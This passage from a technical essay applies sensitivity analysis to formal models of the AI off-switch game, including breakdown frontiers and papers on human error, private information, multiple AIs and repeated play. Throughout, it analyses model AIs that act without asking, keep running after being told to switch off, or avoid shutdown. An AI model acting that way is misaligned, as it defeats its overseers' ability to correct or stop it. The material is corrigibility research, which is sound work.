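Programmers have automated the same kind of search. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes *delta debugging*, an algorithm that starts with an input that crashes a program and removes parts of it as long as the crash persists. In the paper's main example, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the algorithm reduced these to three that still caused the crash.

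The algorithm gains speed by removing large pieces first. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the paper, gives the steps. The algorithm splits the input into two parts and tests each. If one part alone causes the crash, it discards the other. If neither does, it divides the input into smaller pieces and tests each piece alone, and also the whole input without that piece, until the pieces can't get any smaller. This cut the 896 lines of the web page that crashed Mozilla to one line in 57 tests, where trying each line in turn would have taken 896. An input with n parts needs about 2 log₂ n tests in the best case and n² + 3n in the worst. For ten assumptions, the worst case is 130 tests, so a modeller may as well restore them one at a time.

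Zeller notes that the algorithm guarantees only that removing any single part of the final input makes the crash disappear. Removing two at once might bring it back, so one would have to test every subset to be sure of finding the smallest possible input. Whether this matters to a modeller depends on the condition from the full-relaxation test. If relaxations can only hurt the conclusion, no smaller part of the set she finds can reverse it, and one pass through the list is enough. If some relaxations help, she has to repeat the pass until no more assumptions drop out, which can take up to 55 runs for ten assumptions, and the set she finds may still contain a smaller one that reverses the conclusion.

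In Zeller's method, each test has three possible outcomes: the program works, it fails, or the result is unresolved, for instance because the shortened input makes no sense. Some combinations of assumptions make no sense either. For example, a model can't have two supervisors who disagree once the modeller has restored the assumption that there is only one supervisor. She should mark such a run as unresolved instead of counting it as a pass.

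Zeller also found that a shortened input sometimes crashed a program in a different way from the original, so he repeated his tests with a stricter check on where the crash occurred. Similarly, an AI in the off-switch game can fail to defer in two ways, by acting without asking or by switching itself off. Suppose an action has a 45% chance of being good, the AI estimates 80%, the human errs 25% of the time, and asking lowers the payoff by 0.25. The AI acts without asking. If the modeller corrects the AI's estimate, deferring is worth −0.05 and acting −0.10, so the AI switches itself off. Because the AI doesn't defer in either case, the search would rule out overconfidence as a cause of the failure, even though overconfidence led the AI to bypass its supervisor. It is safer to record which option the AI prefers at each step and to treat a change of option as a different failure.

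### Why shares of variance do not answer the question

Specialists in sensitivity analysis often recommend a different kind of joint test, based on *Sobol indices*, for which Ilya Sobol' set out the full framework in 1993. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution, varies all the inputs together, and measures the variance of the output. She then divides this variance into terms due to each input alone and terms due to several inputs acting together, as Ratto and Saltelli describe in *An Efficient Approach to Deal with the Curse of Dimensionality in Sensitivity Analysis Computations*.

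There are two common indices for an input xᵢ and an output y, with V for variance and E for the average:

- The *first-order index* is V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y). It measures how much the average output moves as xᵢ changes.
- The *total index* is E[V(y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / V(y). It measures how much the output still varies, on average, when only xᵢ is free to change.

The gap between an input's first-order and total indices shows how much of its influence depends on other inputs. The clearest case is y = x₁·x₂, where each x is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. Then y is also +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its variance is 1. Whether x₁ is fixed at +1 or −1, y averages 0, because x₂ is as likely to be −1 as +1. The average doesn't change with x₁, so the first-order index of x₁ is 0. If x₂ is fixed instead, at either value, y still switches between +1 and −1 with x₁. Its variance is still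 1, so the total index of x₁ is 1. The two indices of x₂ are the same.

A modeller who used only the first-order indices here would discard both inputs. The total index is a much better screen. If an input's total index is zero, that input makes no difference in any combination she gave a positive probability, so she can fix it and shorten her list.

Neither index shows whether a conclusion flips, because the variance of D does not depend on where D starts or how close it comes to zero. Suppose each relaxation in the three-relaxation table is present with probability one half. The AI's estimate accounts for about 26% of the variance of D, and human error and the cost of asking account for about 37% each. There are no interactions, so the first-order and total indices agree. Now suppose the chance of a good action is 50% and the AI overestimates it at 60%, with the other two relaxations unchanged.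 The effects are the same size as before, so the indices don't change. But D now runs from 0.50 down to 0.16, and the AI defers in all eight cases.

The modeller could instead calculate the indices for the verdict, scoring 1 if the AI defers and 0 if it doesn't. In the original table, each relaxation then has a first-order index of 1/7 and a total index of 4/7, which shows that the verdict depends mostly on combinations. But she can only get these numbers if her runs include the reversal. Specialists usually estimate the indices from random samples, which can easily miss a rare reversal. If only one of 1,024 combinations reverses the conclusion, a hundred random runs have about a 9% chance of including it. If they miss it, the verdict is the same in every run, so its variance is zero and the indices can't be estimated.

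The indices also change with the probabilities the modeller picks. If she is sure that people make errors, she has no reason to give error-free humans a chance of one half. Most methods treat the inputs as independent, but Razavi and colleagues warn that ignoring a dependence between inputs can make the results wrong. Human error and the cost of asking are dependent if, for example, a designer reduces errors by asking more often.

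Razavi and colleagues also mention *regional sensitivity analysis*, which is closer to a modeller's needs. It sorts the runs by whether the output passes a threshold and compares the inputs of the two groups. It also works only if some runs fail. Sobol indices are more helpful later, when the modeller knows the margin is small and wants to decide which quantity to measure more accurately.

### A rule for choosing

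If solving the model is cheap, the modeller should run every combination and skip the rest of this procedure. Otherwise:

1. Run the baseline, each single relaxation and the full relaxation, which takes twelve runs for ten assumptions.
2. If the full relaxation fails, restore the assumptions one at a time, beginning with those whose relaxations have the weakest support, and report the set that remains.
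3. If it passes and every relaxation can only hurt the conclusion, stop, because no combination of them can reverse it.
4. If it passes but some relaxations always help, run the worst case, with the harmful relaxations made and the helpful ones left out.
5. If it passes and the directions are unknown or can change, add a pairwise covering array, which needs only five further runs because its first run is the baseline. Then add any larger combinations that the model's structure makes suspicious, and list those that remain untested.

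## Relaxing assumptions by degrees and finding where the conclusion fails

Each test so far has either kept an assumption or relaxed it by one chosen amount, and that amount can decide the result. In the two-outcome off-switch game with an 80% chance of a good action, a human error rate of 0.12 and an asking cost of 0.12 together stop the AI from deferring, but it defers when both are 0.09. A modeller who thinks the larger figures are realistic and a critic who thinks the smaller ones are can therefore test every combination of assumptions and reach opposite verdicts.

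In *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, Duarte (2026) calls it a "false dichotomy" to debate only whether an assumption is defensible or not. Duarte's method lets an assumption fail for up to a stated share of the population, then raises that share until the data no longer determine whether an effect is positive or negative. With two assumptions, there are two shares to vary, and the threshold at which the conclusion fails becomes a curve.

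### The breakdown frontier

Masten and Poirier (2020), in *Inference on breakdown frontiers*, call this curve the *breakdown frontier*. It separates the combinations of assumptions that lead to a given conclusion from those that do not. They worked it out for studies that compare treated and untreated people. Each person has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the researcher sees only one of them. The conclusion they examine is that at least a certain share of people do better with the treatment.

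Two assumptions allow a researcher to calculate that share exactly:

- *Random assignment* means that, among people with the same observed characteristics, treatment has nothing to do with their possible outcomes. Masten and Poirier measure departures by c, the largest gap between a person's chance of treatment given one of their possible outcomes and the chance based on observed characteristics alone. If 36% of similar people received the treatment and c is 0.03, the true chance for any of them lies between 33% and 39%.
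- *Rank invariance* means that the treatment leaves people's order unchanged, so someone who would earn more than 70% of people with the treatment would also earn more than 70% without it. The measure of departure is t, the share of people for whom this may fail.

Both c and t are zero in the baseline model. On a graph with c on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical axis, the conclusion holds at every point below the frontier. Beyond the frontier, the data are compatible with the conclusion being either true or false. A formal model without data usually gives a definite answer at each point, so its conclusion is false beyond the frontier.

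The shape of the frontier shows whether separate checks are enough. The *average* effect of a treatment doesn't depend on rank invariance, so the frontier for a conclusion about the average is a vertical line, and the researcher only needs to check random assignment. If the frontier slopes downwards, relaxing one assumption further leaves less room to relax the other. The conclusion will then fail when c and t are both set to the largest values that pass alone.

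In the full working paper, Masten and Poirier (2019) apply this to a survey from northern Uganda, where rebels abducted tens of thousands of young people during a twenty-year war. The sample has 448 men with positive wages, and the treatment is not having been abducted. Under both assumptions, an estimated 67% of people earn more if they are not abducted.

The conclusion that at least 10% do so is robust: it holds even if c is as large as 0.06 and rank invariance fails for up to 70% of people. The conclusion that at least half do so is much less robust. If assignment was exactly random, it holds with rank invariance failing for about 25% of people (t = 0.25), but if c is 0.03, rank invariance has to hold for everyone. The conclusion therefore holds under either t = 0.25 or c = 0.03 alone, but fails under both together.

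A c of 0.03 is plausible. Masten and Poirier judged its size by leaving one observed characteristic at a time out of their estimate of each person's chance of treatment. Leaving out age changed the estimate by up to 0.06, and leaving out household size changed it by up to 0.04. The stronger conclusion was already uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 67% estimate extends down to 48%.

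Economists have since drawn breakdown frontiers for several other kinds of study. *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) does so for models of productive efficiency. Picchetti's *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence* (2026) re-examines a well-known study of how family size affects women's employment and finds that the study's conclusion holds only if departures from the two assumptions are very small. Picchetti measures both departures in units of probability, which makes the trade-off between them easy to read. Masten and Poirier think common units are helpful but unnecessary, since people trade hours of leisure against goods without a common unit.

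*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) gives another clear example of a joint reversal. It concludes that, near public schools that gained funding, a New York school-funding reform did not reduce the number of private schools by more than 0.1 on average. This rests on two assumptions: that neighbourhoods with and without the extra funding would otherwise have followed the same trend, and that private schools did not react in advance. Fenaroli relaxes the first by allowing departures from the common trend after the reform of up to M times the largest departure before it. With no advance reaction, the conclusion holds up to an M of about 1.3. If the advance reaction can be up to 0.3 times the eventual effect, the limit falls to about 0.52. The conclusion therefore holds with either an M of 1 or an advance reaction of 0.3 alone, but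 fails when both are allowed.

A frontier can also slope upwards, so a modeller who tests only the largest relaxations could miss a failure at smaller ones. In Fenaroli's other application, on spending after Medicare began to cover prescription drugs, some sizes of advance reaction make the conclusion less robust and others make it more robust. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) recommends reporting results across the whole chosen range, including where the conclusion changes.

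### A frontier for AI deference

The off-switch game has an exact frontier when the AI's belief about U, the value of the action, follows a bell curve. Let the belief have mean m and standard deviation s. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human approves an action of value U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/b)).

She is almost always right when b is close to zero, and her answers approach random guessing as b grows. She errs most often when little is at stake. At b = 1.5, she is wrong 34% of the time about an action worth 1 or −1, but only 2% of the time about an action worth 6 or −6.

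"The Off-Switch Game" gives an example of a confident machine with an unreliable supervisor: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The paper considers it irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

The advantage of deferring, Δ, is again the gain from answers that follow U minus the loss from being overruled at random. Under this error rule, the gain is s² times the average of π(1 − π)/b. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the boundary where Δ is zero but gave no formula for it.

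Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, which is mainly about several AIs acting together, proved that the boundary is remarkably simple. The AI defers exactly when

|m| ≤ s² / (2b),

if an AI that is indifferent counts as deferring. The proof goes as follows.

1. The human is as likely to approve an action worth U as to block one worth −U. Reversing the sign of m therefore leaves Δ unchanged, and it is enough to consider m ≥ 0, where the AI's best alternative to deferring is to act.
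2. Deferring differs from acting only when the human blocks the action, which she does with probability 1/(1 + e^(U/b)). So Δ = −E[U/(1 + e^(U/b))].
3. That probability equals e^(−U/2b) divided by (e^(U/2b) + e^(−U/2b)). Multiplying a bell curve by e^(−U/2b) gives a positive constant times another bell curve, with the same s but with its mean lowered to m − s²/(2b).
4. Δ is therefore a negative constant times the average of U/(e^(U/2b) + e^(−U/2b)) over the shifted curve. This function takes opposite values at U and −U, so its average has the same sign as the shifted mean. Δ is positive when m is below s²/(2b), zero when they are equal, and negative when m is above it.

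If the AI expects the action to be worth 1, the frontier is b = s²/2. The last column of the table converts b into an error rate for small stakes.

| AI's uncertainty, s | Largest b at which it defers | Human's error rate there, for an action worth 1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 29% |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03% |

Suppose the baseline model has s = 2 and a perfectly rational human. One relaxation raises b to 1.5. The other lowers s to 1.2, because the AI may learn more about the action than its designers expected.

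| | Rational human | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | Δ = 0.396: the AI defers | Δ = 0.093: the AI defers |
| s = 1.2 | Δ = 0.136: the AI defers | Δ = −0.163: the AI acts without asking |

At s = 2, the limit on b is 2, so an error level of b = 1.5 is within it. If the human is rational, no limit applies, and the more confident AI still defers. With both relaxations, the limit is 0.72, and b = 1.5 is about twice that.

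The interaction is only 0.003, so adding the separate effects would have predicted the reversal almost exactly. At b = 1.5, lowering s reduces Δ by cutting the gain from the human's information from 0.471 to 0.195. The loss from being overruled at random falls only slightly, from 0.378 to 0.358.

The frontier shows where Δ reaches zero, but not how large Δ is elsewhere. At s = 2 and b = 1.5, for instance, the AI defers with a margin of 0.093, so an asking cost of 0.10 would stop it from deferring. Relaxing a third assumption turns the frontier from a curve into a surface, and the modeller may prefer to draw one curve for each of several asking costs.

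Masten and Poirier also use the area under the frontier as a measure of robustness. In the square where s and b each range from 0 to 2, the AI always defers if only one assumption is relaxed, but it fails to defer in two thirds of the square when both are. If the modeller measures the AI's uncertainty by the variance, s², the failing share is one half. Because the area depends on the scale chosen for each relaxation, it is safer to publish the frontier itself.

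### Why a derivative at the baseline misleads

A quicker way to measure an assumption's importance is to take the derivative of Δ at the baseline, which shows how fast the advantage of deferring falls as the modeller starts to relax the assumption. For human error in this game, the derivative is zero, so ranking assumptions by their derivatives would put human error last, even though a large enough b stops the AI from deferring.

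To see why, start with what a mistake costs. Blocking a good action and approving a bad one both lose |U|, compared with a perfect answer, and the human makes such a mistake with probability 1/(1 + e^(|U|/b)). If f is the density of the AI's belief, the expected loss is

L(b) = ∫ |u| / (1 + e^(|u|/b)) · f(u) du.

Substituting u = bt gives

L(b) = b² ∫ |t| / (1 + e^|t|) · f(bt) dt.

When b is small, f(bt) is close to f(0) wherever the rest of the integrand matters. The integral of t/(1 + e^t) from zero to infinity is π²/12, and the negative half of the range contributes the same amount. So

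L(b) ≈ (π²/6) · b² · f(0),

where π is now the number 3.14159 and not the human's rule. One factor of b is there because a careful human errs only on close calls, which are rare, and the other because errors on close calls cost little. The derivative of b² is zero at b = 0.

Using the b² formula is also risky. With m = 1 and s = 2, f(0) is 0.176 and the baseline margin is 0.396.

| b | Loss predicted by the first derivative | Loss predicted by the b² formula | Actual loss |
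|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.652 | 0.302 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 1.158 | 0.396 |

The first derivative predicts that the AI defers at any b. The b² formula predicts that the AI stops deferring at about b = 1.17. The true limit is 2, so at b = 1.5 the formula wrongly predicts that the AI won't defer. The formula is wrong because it assumes the density stays at f(0) however far the human's errors spread, but a bell curve's density falls in its tails.

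The derivative is zero because the model assumes that people err mostly on close calls. If the human instead errs at a fixed rate e whatever the stakes, the loss is e times the average of |U|, or 1.79e here. The derivative is then 1.79, and the AI stops deferring once e passes 22%. At b = 1.5, the human under the original rule errs about 27% of the time on average, and the AI still defers to her, with Δ = 0.093. If she made the same share of mistakes regardless of the stakes, Δ would be about −0.08 and the AI would not defer. Masten and Poirier warn that a conclusion can be robust by one measure of relaxation and not by another, which happens here even though the average error rate is the same.

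### When the relaxed model has no exact solution

The simple formula for the threshold depends on the bell curve, the particular error rule and free answers. Most models with two relaxations have no such formula, so the modeller has to use a substitute for a full solution. Testing these substitutes on a game with a known answer shows what each can miss.

Simulation is the most direct substitute. The modeller draws many values of U from the AI's belief, compares deferring with acting for each, and averages the results. At s = 1.2 and b = 1.5, the true value is −0.163, and a thousand draws give a standard error of about 0.012, which is small enough to establish that the value is negative. The sign is harder to establish close to the frontier. At b = 0.75, just past the limit of 0.72, the true value is −0.008, and the modeller needs about 9,000 draws to make the standard error half that size.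 Simulation can also miss rare events. If one action in 10,000 is a catastrophe, a thousand draws have about a 90% chance of including none. Each simulation covers only the sizes of relaxation that the modeller tried.

A single bound can cover a whole range of sizes. In this game, |u|/(1 + e^(|u|/b)) is never more than 0.279b, whatever u is. Human error therefore reduces the margin by at most 0.279b, even if the AI's belief doesn't follow a bell curve. Subtracting this from the margin with a rational human gives a lower bound on Δ, which proves that the AI defers up to b = 1.42 when s is 2, and up to b = 0.49 when s is 1.2. The true limits are 2 and 0.72, so the bound is conservative and can't confirm that b = 1.5 passes at s = 2. It also can't show that the joint case fails, because that requires an upper bound on Δ. For the causal models that Duarte studies, a computer can search for the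 tightest possible bounds when there is no formula, but they are guaranteed to be the tightest only if the search finds the true extremes.

If the modeller can solve the model only for very small relaxations, she can estimate the *cross-derivative*, which is the interaction per unit of each relaxation. She divides the interaction between two small relaxations by the product of their sizes, scales the result up to the full relaxations, and adds it to their separate effects. In this game the cross-derivative is zero at exactly b = 0, because the derivative with respect to b is zero there for every s.

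A larger step does not fix the problem. Raising b to 0.5 while lowering s from 2 to 1.2 gives an interaction of −0.016. Extrapolating linearly to b = 1.5 triples this to −0.048, but the true interaction is +0.003. A more confident AI loses more from a slightly unreliable human because more of its belief lies close to zero. At higher error levels, this difference vanishes and then changes sign. The verdict here is the same with either figure, but it might differ in a case closer to the frontier.

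Finally, the modeller can solve extreme cases, in which some quantity goes to zero or infinity and the mathematics simplifies. If b goes to infinity, the human's answers are random, deferring is worth m/2, and the AI never defers when m is positive. This shows that the conclusion must fail once b is large enough, but it doesn't show how large b has to be.

Extreme cases are more likely to mislead when two quantities go to zero together, because the answer can depend on which reaches zero first. Suppose an AI is nearly certain that the action is worth 1 (s is near zero) and the human is nearly perfect (b is near zero). If the human becomes perfect first, the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applies, and the AI defers for any s above zero. If the AI becomes certain first, it has nothing to learn from her, and their corollary implies that it acts without asking whenever b is above zero.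 Both limits end at s = 0 and b = 0, where the AI is indifferent between deferring and acting.

The threshold explains the disagreement. If s² = 4b as both shrink, the limit on m stays at 2 and the AI defers however small they become, whereas if s² = b, the limit stays at 0.5 and the AI acts. A modeller who calls both the AI's doubt and the human's error "negligible" must therefore also say how s² compares with b to determine whether the AI defers.

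## What joint tests show in formal models of AI shutdown and power-seeking

At least nine papers have changed the assumptions of the off-switch game since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it. Three of them have not come up yet. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) has the AI learn what the human wants from preferences she sends it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) gives the AI a different objective. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Overman and Bayati extend the game to many steps.

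| Paper | Assumptions relaxed | Main assumptions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wängberg and colleagues | The AI's beliefs follow a bell curve; human error follows one formula | Free answers, one round, a human who knows the action's value |
| Carey | The AI's payoff matches the human's exactly | One AI |
| Freedman and Gleave | One round; no human error; free answers | One AI, a shared payoff |
| Garber and colleagues | The human knows all that the AI knows | A rational human, free answers, one round, a shared payoff |
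| Neth | The AI maximises expected utility; the human's signals are reliable | Free answers, one round |
| Benavoli and colleagues | No human error; free messages; the human can rank all outcomes | One exchange, AI's starting beliefs known to both sides |
| Nayebi | The human knows all that the AI knows; no human error; one round | A direct reward for waiting, a bounded task payoff |
| Overman and Bayati | One round | One AI |
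| Agrawal and colleagues | One AI; no human error | One round, no communication between the AIs |

Several of these papers relax two assumptions together. Wängberg and colleagues combine human error with unusual beliefs, Benavoli and colleagues combine it with costly messages, and Agrawal and colleagues combine it with a second AI. Garber and colleagues combine private information with limits on what the AI can report. Freedman and Gleave discuss how repeated play, human error and costly answers affect one another, but they don't solve a model with all three.

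Garber and colleagues left three combinations to future work: private information with human error, with repeated play, and with costly answers. Nayebi later studied human error and repeated play, but for an AI with a different objective. The combination of private information and costly answers still appears to be open, as do the combinations of a second AI with private information, costly answers or repeated play.

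### Beliefs and human error

Wängberg and colleagues let the AI hold any belief about the action's value and let the human err in any pattern. The AI still weighs the losses it expects the human to prevent against the gains it expects her to block, as in the earlier game with unequal stakes.

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −5, and the human gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. She prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.40 and blocks an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18, so the AI waits for her decision. If the bad outcome is worth −1 instead, she prevents an expected loss of only 0.08, so the AI acts without waiting. If the human never erred, the AI would wait in both cases, so the conclusion reverses only when the human can err and the bad outcome is worth −1 rather than −5.

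In Benavoli and colleagues' example, a human compares risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the AI uses her comparisons to estimate her taste. It can then adopt a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her. As in the original game, an AI that is already certain of her taste gains nothing by asking, so its margin is zero. Any error on her part then stops it from asking. Any charge for messages also stops it, even if she is perfectly rational.

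They also simulated 1,000 tastes, with 30 noisy comparisons for each. An AI that kept only its best estimate of the human's taste never deferred, whereas AIs that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Replacing a probability distribution with a best guess to save computing time therefore matters once people err or sending messages carries a penalty.

### Private information and missing reports

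Garber and colleagues' File Deletion Game is a clear joint reversal. A human wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system with equal probability. The AI has written code for the job that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. She knows the version and the AI knows the type of code. The AI can run the code, drop it or ask her. Dropping it is worth 0 to both, and running it is worth:

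| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

We test the conclusion that the AI does best by always asking. Two simplifying assumptions support it, and either is enough: the human can see the type of code herself, and the AI can report the type to her. Once she knows the type, she allows the two good combinations and blocks the two bad ones, so always asking is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

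Without either simplification, the human has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she blocks it. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. If the AI always asks, the average payoff is therefore 1. The AI does better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so she blocks it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The average payoff of this plan is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best plan, even though the human is rational and both players want the same thing.

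The same plan is also the best alternative to always asking in the other cells, where it is again worth 7/4. The margins are therefore:

| | AI can report the code type | AI cannot report it |
|---|---|---|
| Human sees the code type | +0.25: always asks | +0.25: always asks |
| Human does not see it | +0.25: always asks | −0.75: runs legacy code alone |

Neither relaxation changes the margin on its own, and the interaction is −1.

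Both assumptions can also be relaxed partially. Let x be the chance that the human can't see the type of code and y the chance that the AI's report doesn't reach her, and suppose the two failures are independent. She then decides without knowing the type with probability xy, so always asking is worth 2 − xy. The other plan is still worth 7/4, so the AI stops always asking when xy is above 1/4. If the human can't see the type half the time, the conclusion fails only when more than half of the AI's reports are lost.

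The two safe cases follow from a general result in the same paper. If the human observes everything relevant that the AI observes, or the AI can report all of it, then the AI always waits in at least one optimal plan, even if neither player knows the full situation. Partial steps toward either condition can make the AI wait less often.

In a variant of the game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the human at first sees only the first digit. The AI's best plan is to ask about both kinds of code, which is worth 1. If the human can see the full version number, the value of always asking rises to 7/6. But the value of a plan in which the AI runs one kind of code without asking rises from 5/6 to 4/3, because the human makes better use of the remaining questions. The AI therefore does best by asking less when the human has more information.

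### When a little communication reduces deference

Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the AI more messages to choose from can make it defer less. An invented example shows how. The AI knows which of three scripts it has written, the human knows which of three machines she is using, and all nine combinations are equally likely. Running the script is worth:

| | Script X | Script Y | Script Z |
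|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | +4 | −3 | +5 |
| Machine 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Machine 3 | +4 | +5 | −3 |

Before asking, the AI may send a message from a fixed vocabulary. With only one message available, it can convey nothing; with two, it can separate the scripts into two groups; and with three, it can identify the script. The next table shows the payoffs summed over the nine combinations.

| Messages available | Always asking | Best plan that does not always ask | AI's choice |
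|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | Always asks |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | Runs X without asking |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | Always asks |

With two messages, an AI that always asks has to use the same message for two scripts. If X and Y share a message, the human on machine 1 allows the script because X would gain more than Y would lose. When the script is Y, it does 3 of damage. The AI can avoid this by running X without asking and using its two messages for Y and Z. The only loss is then 2, when X runs on machine 2. With a third message, each script can have its own, and the AI can avoid both losses.

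A test that compared only "no communication" with "full communication" would show that the AI always asks in both cases, but would miss the failure that occurs when communication is partial. Real communication is usually partial, since people read summaries and skip logs.

Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information could make the AI defer less even when she ignores what the AI's decision to ask reveals. These effects therefore don't depend on the human drawing inferences from that decision.

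In all these cases, the AI acts alone because doing so raises the payoff it shares with the human. Garber and colleagues argue that this could still be a concern. The payoff in the model may leave out part of what people care about, so an AI that avoids shutdown to raise it could be acting against people's wishes. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

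### Adding a second AI

Agrawal and colleagues model two AIs that share one human supervisor. Each AI can act, wait for the supervisor or switch itself off, and both AIs choose at the same time. Everyone receives the same payoff, though the AIs may have different beliefs about it.

If the value of the two AIs' actions together is the sum of their separate values, adding a second AI doesn't change the first AI's choice, because whatever the second AI does adds the same expected amount to each of the first AI's options. Two AIs that would each defer alone therefore also defer together. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any number of AIs, whether or not their beliefs follow a bell curve.

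It can fail when the values don't add. In the main example, each AI controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. If both run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so the joint value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each AI expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, both with a standard deviation of 1. The manager's errors follow the same formula as in the original game, with b = 1.

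If the other campaign is off, each AI prefers to wait. AI 1, for example, expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. When both AIs are active, they expect the following, with AI 1's figure first:

| | AI 2 launches | AI 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| AI 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| AI 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

AI 1 does better by launching, whether or not AI 2 launches. If AI 1 waits while AI 2 launches, the manager may run only campaign 2, and AI 1 expects that campaign to lose money. Once AI 1 launches, AI 2 does better by launching too. The only stable outcome in which neither AI randomises is that both launch without asking, although each would expect to do better if both waited.

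Deference fails in this way only when the model relaxes three assumptions together, by including a second AI, values that are not additive and a human who errs. Relaxing only two of them, whichever two, leaves deference in place.

- With two AIs and human error, but values that add, each AI defers if it would defer alone.
- With one AI and human error, there is no second action for its own to be combined with.
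- With two AIs and values that don't add, but a human who never errs, waiting is never worse for either AI.

Agrawal and colleagues make the last of these points for AIs that know all the values. It also holds for AIs that are uncertain about them, because waiting can only give the human more options, and a perfect human picks the best one whatever the true values are.

They describe the additive case as "knife-edge rather than robust". That is fair for a guarantee covering every AI that defers alone, which has no margin because some of those AIs are exactly at the limit. But an AI with a definite preference for waiting has some margin, which a modeller can calculate. In another of their examples, an AI expects its action to be worth 0.40, with the same standard deviation and value of b as before. By their formula, it defers while its expected value is at most 0.50. If the other AI acts and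 the two actions together are worth an extra 0.15, this AI counts its own action as worth 0.55 and acts too. With an extra 0.05, it would still wait.

### Repeated play and the cost of careful questions

Freedman and Gleave show that repeating the game can make the AI stop deferring to the human, even if no other assumption is relaxed. In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the AI has two possible actions, one worth −1 per round and the other +1. It knows neither value. It proposes the bad action and the human tells it to switch off. If the game had only one round, the AI would lose nothing by obeying. But with 99 rounds left, by staying on it might learn that the other action is good and earn up to 99. So instead of switching off, it does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next.

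They fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without asking the AI to switch off. She can then keep "switch off" for cases where nothing else is worth trying, and the AI has no reason to ignore it.

The repair assumes that she chooses correctly between the replies. Freedman and Gleave argue that this becomes less plausible as games get longer, because people find it hard to judge plans with many steps. Their remedy is to ask only about small, simple steps, but this increases the total burden of asking. Their extreme example is a household robot that asks permission before it touches a couch cushion.

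This example uses invented numbers to show how the repairs conflict. Suppose a task has 12 equal parts, worth 1 in total if all go well and −1 if all go badly. The AI can ask about one part at a time or group several into a single question. Each group has an 80% chance of being good. The human's error rate is 2% when judging one part and rises by 2 percentage points with each added part, reaching 24% for the whole task. If asking carried no penalty, the advantage of deferring would be 0.20 minus her error rate. Each question lowers that advantage by a fixed amount.

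| Parts per question | Questions | Answers are free | Each answer costs 0.02 | Each answer costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.42 |

When answers carry no penalty, asking about the smallest steps works best. With a penalty of 0.02 per answer, the AI defers only if the questions are of medium size, and with a penalty of 0.05 it does not defer at any size. Yet a penalty of 0.05 would be harmless with a human who never errs, because the AI could ask once about the whole task and keep a margin of 0.15. Human error alone is also harmless, because the AI could ask about small steps without penalty. But asking about small steps works only if the penalty is low, and asking about the whole task works only if the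 human can judge large plans.

Freedman and Gleave don't regard every such failure as dangerous. The AIs in their examples tend to pause, gather information or act on things they are fairly sure about, and seldom carry out a plan the human has rejected. An assistant that asked before every small action would defer perfectly but be useless. They suggest studying degrees of deference instead of whether an AI always defers, which would give a modeller a different conclusion to test.

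### Changing what the AI wants

Nayebi uses a different method to get a result that still holds when several assumptions are relaxed. In the original game, the AI waits because the human's answer is useful, whereas Nayebi's AI waits because its objective directly rewards waiting. The objective has five parts, in descending order of weight: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can compensate for failing to wait.

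Suppose the task payoff lies between −5 and 5, as in the File Deletion Game, and has a weight of 1. If the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect is 1, weights of 23, 13, 12 and 11 on the other four parts satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 and acting scores −1, so an AI that acts without waiting loses 2 × 23 = 46. The most it can gain from lying, irreversible effects and the task together is 24 + 11 + 10 = 45, so it always waits.

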